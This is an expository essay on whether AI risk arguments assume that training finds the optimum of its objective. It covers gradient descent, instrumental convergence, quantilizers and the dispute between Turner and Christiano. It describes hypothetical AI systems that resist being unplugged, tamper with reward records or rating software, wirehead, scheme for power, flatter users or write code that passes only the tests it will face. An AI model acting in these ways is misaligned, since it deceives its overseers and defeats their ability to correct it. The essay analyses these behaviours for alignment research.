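# Do AI Risk Arguments Wrongly Assume That Training Reaches the Optimum of Its Objective?

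## What an optimum is and what gradient descent does

In machine learning, engineers make a computer program by adjusting numbers until it does well on examples, instead of writing its rules by hand. Most current AI systems are neural networks, functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers usually set these numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly changes all of them slightly, each time in the direction that most improves the score on a small batch of examples.

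People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have often reasoned about such systems by asking what would score best. Suppose a company trains a system to maximize a number on a display. Seizing control of the display might produce the highest possible number, so they argue that a capable enough system will seize it. This is called argmax reasoning, after the mathematical term for the input at which a function is largest. Critics reply that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only local information, so it isn't guaranteed to reach the best-scoring solution, and a prediction about that solution may describe a system that no training run would produce. Both sides use terms from optimization theory, and much of the dispute comes from using them loosely.

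### Objectives and optima

The objective is the number that training pushes down or up. Engineers call it a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. Multiplying by minus one turns one into the other, so the choice is mostly convention. The adjustable numbers inside the network are its parameters, or weights. A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions, such as a network that takes in a chess position and outputs a move, or one that takes in a text and outputs the next word. Because chance affects an action's results, people usually score a policy by its expected reward, the average over everything that might happen.

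A global optimum is the allowed setting with the best value of the objective. A local optimum is at least as good as the settings close to it. For example, the graph of f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x, where lower is better, has two valleys. The bottom of the left valley is near x = −1.47, where f is about −5.44, and the bottom of the right valley is near x = 1.35, where f is about −2.62. Both points are local minima, and the left one is also the global minimum.

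### The update rule

Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeats one operation:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ)

Here wₜ is the list of parameters after t steps, and ∇f(wₜ) is the gradient, which points in the direction of f's fastest increase from wₜ and has a length equal to the steepness in that direction. The learning rate η is a small positive number. Each step moves the parameters a little in the direction opposite the gradient.

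From x = 2 in the example, the slope is 17. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step leads to 2 − 0.01 × 17 = 1.83, the next to about 1.72, and after ten steps x is about 1.43. It then approaches 1.35 and stays there, in the worse valley. Reaching the better one would require climbing the hump near x = 0.13, and small downhill steps never climb. Starting at x = −2 would have led to the global minimum. A large first step from x = 2 would have too, since a learning rate of 0.2 moves x to −1.4, past the hump, and small steps from there lead to the global minimum. The search is local in the sense that its outcome depends on the starting point and the path.

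*Optimization* (Sutherland, 2025), lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, derives the minimum amount by which a small step must lower f. Let β be the fastest rate at which the slope changes along a step. If η is below 2/β, the step lowers f by at least η(1 − ηβ/2) times the squared length of the gradient. Between x = 1.83 and x = 2 the slope changes at a rate of at most 40, so the first step above had to lower f by at least 0.01 × 0.8 × 17², or about 2.31, and it lowered f by about 2.35.

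If every step lowers the loss and the loss has a lower bound, the decreases must shrink to zero, and by the inequality the gradient must shrink to zero too. Gradient descent therefore approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, except when the loss settles while the weights grow forever because no finite setting attains the lowest value. On a convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, every stationary point is a global minimum. On any other function, it may be a local minimum or a saddle point, from which the function slopes down in some directions and up in others. The guarantee doesn't determine whether gradient descent reaches the minimum at 1.35 or the one at −1.47.

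SGD replaces the true gradient with an estimate:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on a random sample of the training data. Any single gₜ is somewhat wrong, but on average it equals the true gradient. The guarantee survives in a weaker form. Under mild conditions, as Sutherland reports, SGD will at some point reach a spot where the expected gradient is smaller than any chosen ε, given a number of steps on the order of 1/ε⁴. That is still a promise of nearly flat ground and no more.

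Neural networks can have regions where the loss is flat but not at its minimum. Sutherland's smallest example has one weight w and outputs wx when that is positive and zero otherwise. The single training example has input 1 and target output 1. For positive w, the loss is (w − 1)², with a perfect solution at w = 1. For negative w, the output is always zero and the loss is always 1, so the gradient is zero and a run that starts at w = −0.5 never moves. The notes leave open whether large networks on real data contain regions like this, and whether SGD falls into them if they do. The fact that SGD is local doesn't settle either question, because SGD is local by definition.

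### Three things one can optimize

So far, optimization has meant adjusting parameters to lower a training loss. Arguments about AI risk often concern policies or plans instead. Some compare the trained policy with every possible policy by expected reward. Others concern a system that itself has a goal, considers several courses of action, and takes the one that best serves the goal.

Chess shows how much these can differ. Suppose engineers train a network to copy the moves of mediocre players, and it copies every move in the training set perfectly. Its parameters are then at a global optimum of the training loss, but its policy is far from optimal for winning. It also may not plan at all, since it might match positions to moves without looking ahead. An old-fashioned chess program, by contrast, may search every line of play four moves deep and pick the best by a formula that a programmer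 wrote. It optimizes exactly over plans without having been trained. So "SGD does not find global optima", even if true, is a statement about parameters. It doesn't imply that a trained system will plan badly, and good planning isn't evidence that a system's parameters are at an optimum.

Commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, debated a similar point with him. One distinguished networks that have learned rules of thumb that happen to earn high reward from systems that search for reward directly. The commenter's examples of direct search were AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, and the tree search in game-playing programs like AlphaGo, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. Turner answered that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was still extremely good without the tree search, and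 that he would call such a system reward-driven only if most of its optimization came from the search. Another commenter replied that a tree search with enough time converges on the best move despite any errors in the network that guides it. Both can be right because they are describing different amounts of search. One has to measure how much of a given system's skill comes from search.

### Optimized for, optimal for, optimizing for

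Ordinary English makes all this harder to keep straight, as Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who posts as LawrenceC, pointed out in a 2024 comment on the forum LessWrong (also in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*). Three phrases sound alike but mean different things.

A thing is optimized for X if some process shaped it by favoring more X. If a baker spends twenty years adjusting a bread recipe to get a better crust, the recipe is optimized for crust, even though a better recipe may well exist and the recipe itself has no goals.

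Something is optimal for X if no alternative does better on X. A straight path across a flat field is optimal for minimizing distance, even if the farmer laid it along an old fence without thinking about distance.

A thing is optimizing for X if it is itself comparing options and choosing among them based on X. A shopper who checks prices in three supermarkets and buys from the cheapest is optimizing for cost, even if she misses a cheaper shop elsewhere in town.

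A trained network is optimized for low training loss more or less by construction. Whether it is optimal depends on how well training went, and whether it is optimizing for anything depends on what it computes internally. LawrenceC describes two ways people confuse these properties. One is to treat the output of an optimization process as the optimal solution. The other is to assume that a policy selected for scoring well on an objective must use that objective to choose its actions. He grants that reasoning about the best possible policies is sometimes valuable, as long as nobody mistakes them for the policies that training produces.

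A commenter under Turner's essay argued that the second slip matters little. On this view, agents "optimized to increase reward" and agents "motivated to increase reward" differ only in capability, since a strong enough agent would do better by running an internal procedure that adapts to whatever raises reward. This forecast about where heavy training leads may be correct, but it needs its own evidence and doesn't justify treating the two descriptions as synonyms in the meantime.

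### Where a trained model falls short

Training loss is the average loss over the examples in the training set. Engineers usually care about the average loss over new examples from the same source, which statisticians call the expected or population risk. The two can differ greatly. For example, a program that stores every training photograph with its label, and answers "cat" to any other picture, has zero training loss but is useless on new pictures. Engineers can't compute the population risk exactly, so they estimate it on examples held back from training. Even a good estimate applies only to the conditions those examples came from. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) mentions a vision model that learned to associate foliage with insects and can fail when the insects appear against an unusual background.

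Learning theory splits a model's total shortfall on new data into three parts. Write L for the loss on new data, and consider four functions: f\*, the best function of any kind; f_class, the best one that the chosen network can represent with any setting of its weights; f_train, the representable function with the lowest training loss; and f_out, the function that the training run in fact delivered. Then

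L(f_out) − L(f\*) = [L(f_class) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_train) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_out) − L(f_train)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from using a network that cannot represent every function. The second is the estimation error, which comes from training on a finite sample. The third is the optimization error, which comes from not finishing the minimization.

*Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains that a bigger network lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error by overfitting, while more data lowers the estimation error but requires more computation to reach the same optimization error. The usual reference for treating optimization error as something to trade off against the other errors is *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007). When examples are scarce and computing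 time is plentiful, one may as well minimize the training loss completely. In slides on the subject, Bottou contrasts this with large-scale learning, where computing time is the binding limit. Finishing the minimization may then not be the best use of that time.

Maier and colleagues use the split to attack what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model which truly satisfies its objective. They write that none of the three terms can be negative, but the optimization error can be, because they define it by the loss on new data. If the losses on new data were 0.10 for f\*, 0.13 for f_class, 0.18 for f_train and 0.17 for f_out (invented figures), the approximation error would be 0.03, the estimation error 0.05, and the optimization error −0.01. The unfinished model would do better on new data than the training optimum. Engineers exploit this when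 they deliberately stop training early.

The other convention measures optimization error on the training loss, where f_train is the minimum by definition and the gap cannot be negative. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, as does Sutherland. Under this convention, the exact equation becomes an upper bound, in which the statistical term is twice the largest difference between training loss and new-data loss over every function in the class. *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability* (2016) warns readers about the mismatch between the two conventions, since results on how fast an algorithm converges normally concern the training version.

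The formula omits a fourth gap, between the objective and what the designers want. If the objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, all three errors could be zero and the model would still be optimizing the proxy instead.

The critics' complaint about "local" search concerns the optimization error. A search that stops at x = 1.35 leaves the loss higher than necessary, and neither a larger sample nor a different measure of success changes that. But locality can matter even when this error is zero. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, v and w, and must output 1 when given 1. Its training loss is (vw − 1)², so every pair with vw = 1 is a global minimum, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1). Where SGD starts and how it moves determine which pair it reaches. All these pairs compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which one that is.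 In a large network, though, two settings of the weights can both have zero training loss and still behave quite differently on inputs that were not in the training set.

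## What the early risk writings assumed about optimization

Early writers on AI risk said little about training losses. Stephen Omohundro's favorite example was a robot whose goal is to win chess games, and he assumed someone had already built it. Whether he and the others assumed too much optimization depends on what does the optimizing in each text and how thoroughly the author expected it to optimize.

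### The chess robot and the superintelligent planner

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because nearly all of them will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The definition applied whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He argued that a chess robot that fits the definition will resist being unplugged, because it can't win games while unplugged, and will try to acquire more computing power.

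The optimizer here is a finished agent choosing actions. Omohundro argued that it would get closer and closer to choosing perfectly, though it might not do so from the start. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel, and never end up better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid this sort of waste only by acting as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Business competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the flaws that a competitor is currently exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible flaw, and Omohundro expected it to remove them all wherever doing so didn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave as a rational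 economic agent.

Omohundro (2013) kept this view in *Rational agents have universal drives*. He wrote that a sufficiently powerful system should aim to "closely approximate" optimal behavior for its level of resources, and he described rational systems as a kind of attracting surface for self-improving systems.

This is itself a claim about where a search ends up. A self-improving agent starts with whatever mind it has and makes the changes that mind suggests, so the result could depend on the start and the path, as it does in gradient descent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an example of a change that leaves an agent incoherent. The agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it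 decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that changes like this are rarer than ones that help, but says she doesn't know. Omohundro's argument shows that an incoherent agent would benefit from becoming coherent, but not how coherent it would become or how quickly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) requires an agent to notice that certain intermediate aims would help it, but not to find the best plan. Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and he writes of an intelligent search for "instrumentally optimal plans and policies". His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent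 agents are likely to pursue them. He also warns that nobody should expect to predict which plan a superintelligence would choose, because it might think of one that never occurred to us.

He lists three ways to predict what such an agent wants: knowing what goal its designers successfully gave it, knowing which human brain they copied it from, or working out what would be useful for almost any goal. He doesn't propose inferring its goals from a training process.

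Bostrom also implicitly disagrees with Omohundro about coherence. He sees no strong general reason for agents to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. A clever bookmaker can take money from an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves the effort of fixing them.

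In one footnote, however, he does reason about an exact maximizer. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips makes them, then uses spare resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as nothing else has higher expected utility. This conclusion depends on the agent acting on even a vanishingly small gain in the probability that it has met its goal.

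### Extreme solutions

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) is a comment on the website Edge.org by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the solution. Imagine a program that schedules delivery vans and is scored only on arrival times. Fuel, noise and the drivers' hours don't enter the score, so the program will increase any of them whenever that improves arrival times. If they had no effect on arrival times, changing them wouldn't affect the score, and the program might leave them at any value.

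Russell had a decision-maker in mind, since he says in the same comment that the concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, with quality measured by a utility function that a human designer has presumably specified. But his sentence about variables is more general. It would apply to SGD adjusting a network's weights as well as to a robot comparing plans, and the word "often" allows exceptions. He doesn't say there how hard a system must optimize before the extremes appear, which is a separate mathematical question.

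Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a page from a reference site on which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about AI alignment, is more explicit. A programmer writes down a goal U as a stand-in for V, what the programmer really values. The programmer thinks through a set of possible policies, Π_N, and sees that the best of them for U, called π₁, is also good for V. The AI searches a different set, Π_M, which contains π₁ but also an option π₀ that the programmer never considered. The trouble comes when

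argmax over Π_N of E[U | π] = π₁, argmax over Π_M of E[U | π] = π₀, and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

In other words, the best policy the AI can find for U is far worse for V than the one the programmer expected.

The page's example comes from a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing its sensory data. He expected this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better by building a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived and then compress enormously, a larger gain than any discovery or painting could provide.

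A related hypothesis from Yudkowsky, edge instantiation, is that the true maxima of such goals will tend to look, in Arbital's words, "strange, weird, and extreme" to us. In his example, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, meaning four buckets of water, and the AI floods the workshop because its utility function rises with the amount of water. If the programmer instead sets the utility to 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less, the AI still floods the workshop, because somebody might remove some water and flooding raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the programmer then tells the AI to accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.999, flooding still qualifies, and the AI may well choose it if any stage of its reasoning picks the plan that scores highest on some other measure, such as disk space saved.

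This last step matters for the dispute over argmax reasoning because it drops the assumption that the system as a whole maximizes anything. It assumes instead that at least one part of the system searches hard and happens to favor the extreme plan. That is easy to believe of a planner built from search procedures, but someone would have to examine a trained network to find out whether it has such a part.

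An Arbital page briefly discusses training. It notes that a criterion an AI learned in training, like one a programmer wrote, can look fine during development and fail once the AI has more options. The page also warns that we should not worry less about where a utility function's maximum lies just because the function is large, complicated and learned. Even here, the maximum is over the options open to the AI, not over its possible weights.

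### Bostrom on reinforcement learning

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom came much closer to a claim about training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to score better. Bostrom wrote that methods for doing this "typically involve creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He concluded that reinforcement learning looked unpromising because a more intelligent system of this kind would tend to wirehead, meaning it would take control of the signal instead of doing its task.

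The term wireheading comes from rats with electrodes in their pleasure centers, which pressed a button for stimulation and ignored food. Omohundro had earlier been more cautious than Bostrom, arguing that whether a system wireheads depends on how its utility function is formulated. A chess robot whose goal is to maximize the register that counts its wins can increase the register without playing, but a robot whose goal is to win games gains nothing from a false count. Bostrom in effect treated all reinforcement learners like the first robot.

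Alex Turner called Bostrom's passage "nonsense" in his 2024 essay. In the most useful modern methods, he argued, reward controls how strongly training changes the network. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of this type, shows what he means. After an action a in situation s, the training code changes the parameters θ by the rule

θ ← θ + η R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, R is the reward that followed, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a program has one parameter, starting at zero, and goes left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50%. It goes left and earns a reward of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises to 0.1 and the probability of going left rises to about 52.5%. A reward of 4 would have raised it to about 55%. The program itself never sees the 2 or the 4. Turner adds that PPO, a popular later method, scales the change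 by how much better an action turned out than expected, and not by the raw reward.

On average these changes push toward higher expected reward, but we can't tell from the update rule whether the policy itself is optimizing for reward. Turner also claimed that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to produce a system that intentionally seeks reward. He pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgments of a model's answers supply the reward, had become one of the best available tools for alignment, although Bostrom had found reinforcement learning unpromising for that purpose. Turner acknowledged what he considered the best counterargument, that human brains seem to do something like reinforcement learning and people often care about things closely tied to their own reward.

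A commenter under the essay defended Bostrom by looking up which algorithms he had described. *Superintelligence* describes learners that gradually build an evaluation function, which assigns values to states, actions or policies, and gives a backgammon program as an example. The commenter regarded temporal-difference learning as the canonical method of this kind. A program that uses it estimates the total future reward from each position. After a move, it shifts the old position's estimate toward the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new position. When it plays, it can compare the positions its possible moves lead to and pick the one with the highest estimate. Such a program does compare options by predicted reward, using an argmax that a programmer wrote into its code.

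The opposing side answered that REINFORCE was published in 1992, 22 years before the book, and that a recent study by the AI company Cohere had found it better than PPO for training language models on human feedback. The commenter replied that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't create new capabilities, and thought a fairer comparison was DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner that builds a model of its environment and improves its behavior by simulating the results of its actions.

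The defense reads Bostrom correctly, so Turner's reply to him partly fails. But it doesn't justify the whole passage. The backgammon program chooses among legal moves, and tampering with the reward isn't one of them, so it has no estimate of how much reward tampering would bring. Bostrom recognized this gap and said that wireheading was likely in an agent that understood the world well enough to think of it. That forecast is about a future planner whose final goal is its own reward. He had reason to worry about such a planner, but "typically" was too broad because the field already included policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

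### Why anyone studied ideal agents

The early writings assumed ideal agents partly for practical reasons. Bostrom wanted to draw conclusions about machines whose inner workings might be opaque to human analysis, and one can work out what would help an agent reach its goals without knowing how it thinks. An ideal agent is also easy to define as one that takes the action with the highest expected utility, and theorists can start proving things from that definition. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom "primarily philosophical" and set out to formalize them. Such arguments would be much harder to formalize for a network full of half-understood rules of thumb.

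Since a model's convenience is a poor reason to think it accurate, the early writers relied on the expectation, from Omohundro's convergence argument, that powerful systems would come close to the ideal. Grace replies that nothing physical can reach the ideal, because exact utility maximization is computationally intractable. She calls every real goal-directed system a "pseudo-agent" and places these systems along a range. A thermostat is at one end, and a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees is far along it. She also imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably for years without looking for a strange new way to do it or tending to become more coherent. Nobody knows how far along this range a system must be before it becomes dangerous, or how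 strongly economic and technical pressures push systems in that direction.

AlphaGo, a planner, suited the picture of AI that Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell already had, but it became famous in 2016, after they had written all of the texts discussed here. The games in their examples were chess and backgammon. Russell later argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that people couldn't just switch off a superintelligent machine, any more than they could beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison only requires AlphaGo to play better than its opponent, not optimally. AlphaGo didn't play optimally, since its own successors beat it.

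### Doubts about maximizing

Some of the people most worried about maximizers tried to design alternatives. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, proposed one called the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Taylor started with the example of an AI that someone tells to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

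A quantilizer needs a utility function and also a base distribution γ, which says how likely each action would be in some ordinary source of behavior, such as a human trader. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of γ, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for any cost c that is never negative,

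expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

If a human trader would take a market-crashing action once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions (q = 0.01) will take it at most once in 100. A maximizer will take it whenever that action scores highest. A smaller q yields more utility but weakens the guarantee, and as q approaches zero the quantilizer becomes a maximizer.

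Taylor was also answering an old objection to "satisficing", the strategy of settling for any option that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, because that would be good enough too. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the people whose actions γ describes would rarely do it. As MIRI acknowledges, the design depends heavily on the choice of γ, and quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty may be that the bound weakens with each decision. If a machine picks from the top 10% at each of three decisions in a row, a particular harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely as under γ.

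Quantilizers concern how a finished agent chooses its actions, not SGD. Still, researchers would not have looked for an alternative to maximizing if they had thought every capable system must maximize.

Yudkowsky denies that training a system on an objective gives it that objective as a goal. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Yudkowsky says that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that is "locally aligned with the loss function on a particular range of test cases" and goes wrong elsewhere. On his view, networks that fit the training data equally well can have different goals. He has often used human evolution as an analogy for this. Carlsmith also quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who expects the first artificial minds to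 be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal.

Neither of them thinks this makes AI safe. They expect such a mind to reflect on itself, resolve its internal conflicts in ways that are hard to predict, and then use enormous power to maximize whatever goal results. Carlsmith observes that the argument for disaster then relies on extreme optimization turning small differences in values into near-total losses, and that its proponents would need to say much more about when and why this happens. He also notes that human minds are messy and reflect on themselves too, so the same reasoning might imply that most people's values would lead to disaster as well.

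### How well the charge fits each text

Omohundro's papers, Bostrom's 2012 paper and Russell's comment contain no claim that training will find the best-scoring network, which is the charge read literally. A looser version of the charge is that these writers expected a finished system to pick the best option open to it. One can test this version by replacing the perfect planner in each argument with a merely good one.

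Omohundro's chess robot would still resist being unplugged, since even a modest planner can see that it can't win games without power. But his argument also requires self-improving agents to converge on rationality, and the looser charge has some force against that claim. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is almost unaffected, because a good planner can see the use of money and time. His footnote about 32 paperclips fails, however, since a planner that ignores tiny gains would stop checking whether it had made them.

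If Bostrom made a mistake in the *Superintelligence* passage, it was to treat the training signal as the system's goal. Even a policy with the highest possible expected reward needn't have that goal, so the objection that SGD is a local search doesn't address the mistake.

Russell's sentence about unconstrained variables is about systems that are "optimizing", so how widely it applies depends on how much optimization it takes to produce extremes. Arbital's formula for an unforeseen maximum uses an argmax, but the argument needs only a search good enough to find an option that beats π₁ on U and is much worse for V. The cauldron example depends more on strong optimization, because an agent that stops at the first adequate plan may well stop at four buckets. It floods the room only if some part of it pushes for the last 0.09 percentage points or for some other extreme.

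Taylor proposed her design to avoid maximizing, so the criticism can't apply to it. Yudkowsky holds nearly the opposite of the view that critics attribute to the field, because he expects trouble from training's failure to instill the objective it uses. The looser criticism could apply to his assumption that, after training, the system will pursue whatever goal it ends up with to the extreme.

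## The charge against argmax reasoning, and the first reply

The early writers mostly made no claim about what training would find, but some later arguments do. One comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in the *Appendices* (2022) to an essay on AI takeover. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of tasks and rewards it based on human ratings and automated checks. Honest work earns Alex a good score. But Magma's servers compute and store the reward, so Alex might score higher by editing the record of its actions before the raters see it, or by changing the rating software to record a thumbs down as a thumbs up. Cotra is unsure how often a model would try anything so blatant, and considers it less speculative that a model would exploit the raters' biases in subtler ways. If companies keep training more powerful models in this way without special precautions,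 she expects an AI takeover eventually.

Critics hear an argument like this one:

1. Training selects for behavior that scores high on an objective.
2. The behavior that scores highest on that objective is harmful.
3. Therefore, training will produce harmful behavior.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A university that admits students by exam score selects for high scores, but it doesn't end up with the best exam-takers in the world. The argument also needs the often unstated premise that training finds the highest-scoring behavior, or comes close enough to do the same harm.

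"Close enough" has to mean close in behavior, not just in score. In an invented example, a model that answers customers honestly gets a thumbs up 96% of the time, one that flatters them gets 97%, and one that hacks the ratings database gets 100%. If training produces the honest model, it scores within four points of the maximum but neither flatters customers nor hacks the database.

Cotra's argument needs a weaker premise than the missing one. She expects training to move from honest work toward a higher-scoring alternative, whether or not it ever reaches the best possible policy.

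### Turner's essay on reward

Alex Turner attacked this style of reasoning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), two years before he called Bostrom's passage on reinforcement learning nonsense. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, like someone who would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat pizza without enjoying it. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally or search for it.

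Turner denies that reinforcement learning generally produces reward optimizers. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a learned model of how its environment will respond. The original text was broader, since Turner thought the main lessons also applied to agents that plan with a model, though he expected the setup to affect what they came to value. He accepted that AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent, maximizes reward, and allowed that some practical algorithm might produce reward optimizers too.

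Turner's central example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At that moment the network is probably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the resulting update strengthens the computations that handle those things. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It never put trash away in order to get the button pressed, so training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. A robot that cares about trash also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about pressing buttons.

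Turner described a way that an agent could come to optimize for reward. If a person thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" and then eats it, the reward strengthens that thought as well, and with enough repetition the person may come to want reward for its own sake. Turner expected generally intelligent agents to have some motives like this, but weaker than their main ones.

Turner argued in the comments that reward controls how strongly training changes the policy, which doesn't tell us what the policy aims at. He later used the same point against Bostrom. When a commenter said that gradient ascent ends up at high values of the reward function, Turner agreed and said he expected it to find policies with very high reward, but he didn't think this made the policies optimize for reward.

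### A search objection and a motive objection

So the essay contains two separate objections, and Turner could lose one and keep the other.

The search objection is that training may never reach the highest-scoring policy. Theorems guarantee that some methods will reach it. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state of the world and repeatedly updates each estimate using those of the states that can follow. A huge reward in one distant state gradually raises the estimates for every state on the way there. If people learned like this, and cocaine on the other side of the world offered the largest reward, they would all travel to get it. But an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so Turner argues that the theorems don't apply to real agents, "even in spirit". He also illustrates the exploration problem with an imagined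 agent that likes raspberries and deliberately avoids a maze containing a far more rewarding blueberry.

The motive objection is that even a perfect score doesn't reveal what a policy is after. In Turner's simplest case, an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal, and one that heads for anything red will all score perfectly. To tell them apart, one would have to put them in a room with a blue goal, a red ball and an unguarded reward button. Cotra describes a similar experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow. When they later gave it a choice between gems and yellow objects, it went for the yellow objects.

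*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in 2025 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from the motive objection. It calls something an "X-seeker" if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to X. The term describes behavior, not the mechanism inside the network. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists three kinds of system that training might favor. Fitness-seekers want to influence what the deployed AI does, or want something that leads closely to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want the influence as a means to power, which they can use for almost any long-term goal. Kludges want a collection of things that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the particular tests it will face. In their optimal forms, all three behave the same way in training,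 so they can't be distinguished by their training scores.

A better search algorithm would weaken the search objection but not the motive objection. The motive objection isn't especially comforting, though, since schemers are among the systems that could earn the perfect score. Turner also drew on human evolution, as Yudkowsky had, but to argue that training needn't instill reward as a goal. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes directly and through relatives, yet people mostly don't pursue it. Turner concluded that "we select for X, so we get something that optimizes X" is an invalid rule of inference. One counterexample proves that but doesn't show how often the rule fails.

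### Christiano's reply

The longest-running dispute in the essay's comments began with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies and that an alignment strategy might try to exploit this, but he didn't see why it changed the conclusion.

Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to do the task. Gradient descent selects for higher scores, so he usually expects it to favor the reward-seeking policy over time. More generally, if model A has lower loss than model B, that is a strong prima facie reason to expect gradient descent to learn A. The reason isn't conclusive, and a critic can rebut it by naming a specific way the search fails. Christiano thought Turner hadn't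 named one. Pointing out that the loss landscape is complicated wouldn't be enough, because it is just as complicated when training works.

This also challenges the motive objection, because it implies that the motives don't earn equal reward. Suppose, again with invented figures, that raters misjudge 20 of 1,000 answers, rewarding a confident error over a correct answer. A model that always tries to be correct earns 980 points, while one that always predicts what the raters will reward earns 1,000. Christiano argued that rewards and task completion diverge like this even during intended behavior, unless designers take extraordinary care. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, similarly argued that models trained on human feedback could almost always do slightly better by working out which action people would rate highest.

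Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that other things might not be equal. Regularization, a common training technique that penalizes some solutions (for instance, those with large weights), could favor one policy even if another systematically earned slightly more reward. Christiano had asked for this type of specific answer, but Byrnes didn't show that regularization would favor doing the task over seeking reward.

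Christiano's test case was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next piece of text. Its weights were random at the start of training, so it wasn't yet thinking about the meanings of words. Christiano asked how GPT-3 got beyond statistical associations between words if gradient descent can't discover a way of thinking that a network doesn't already use.

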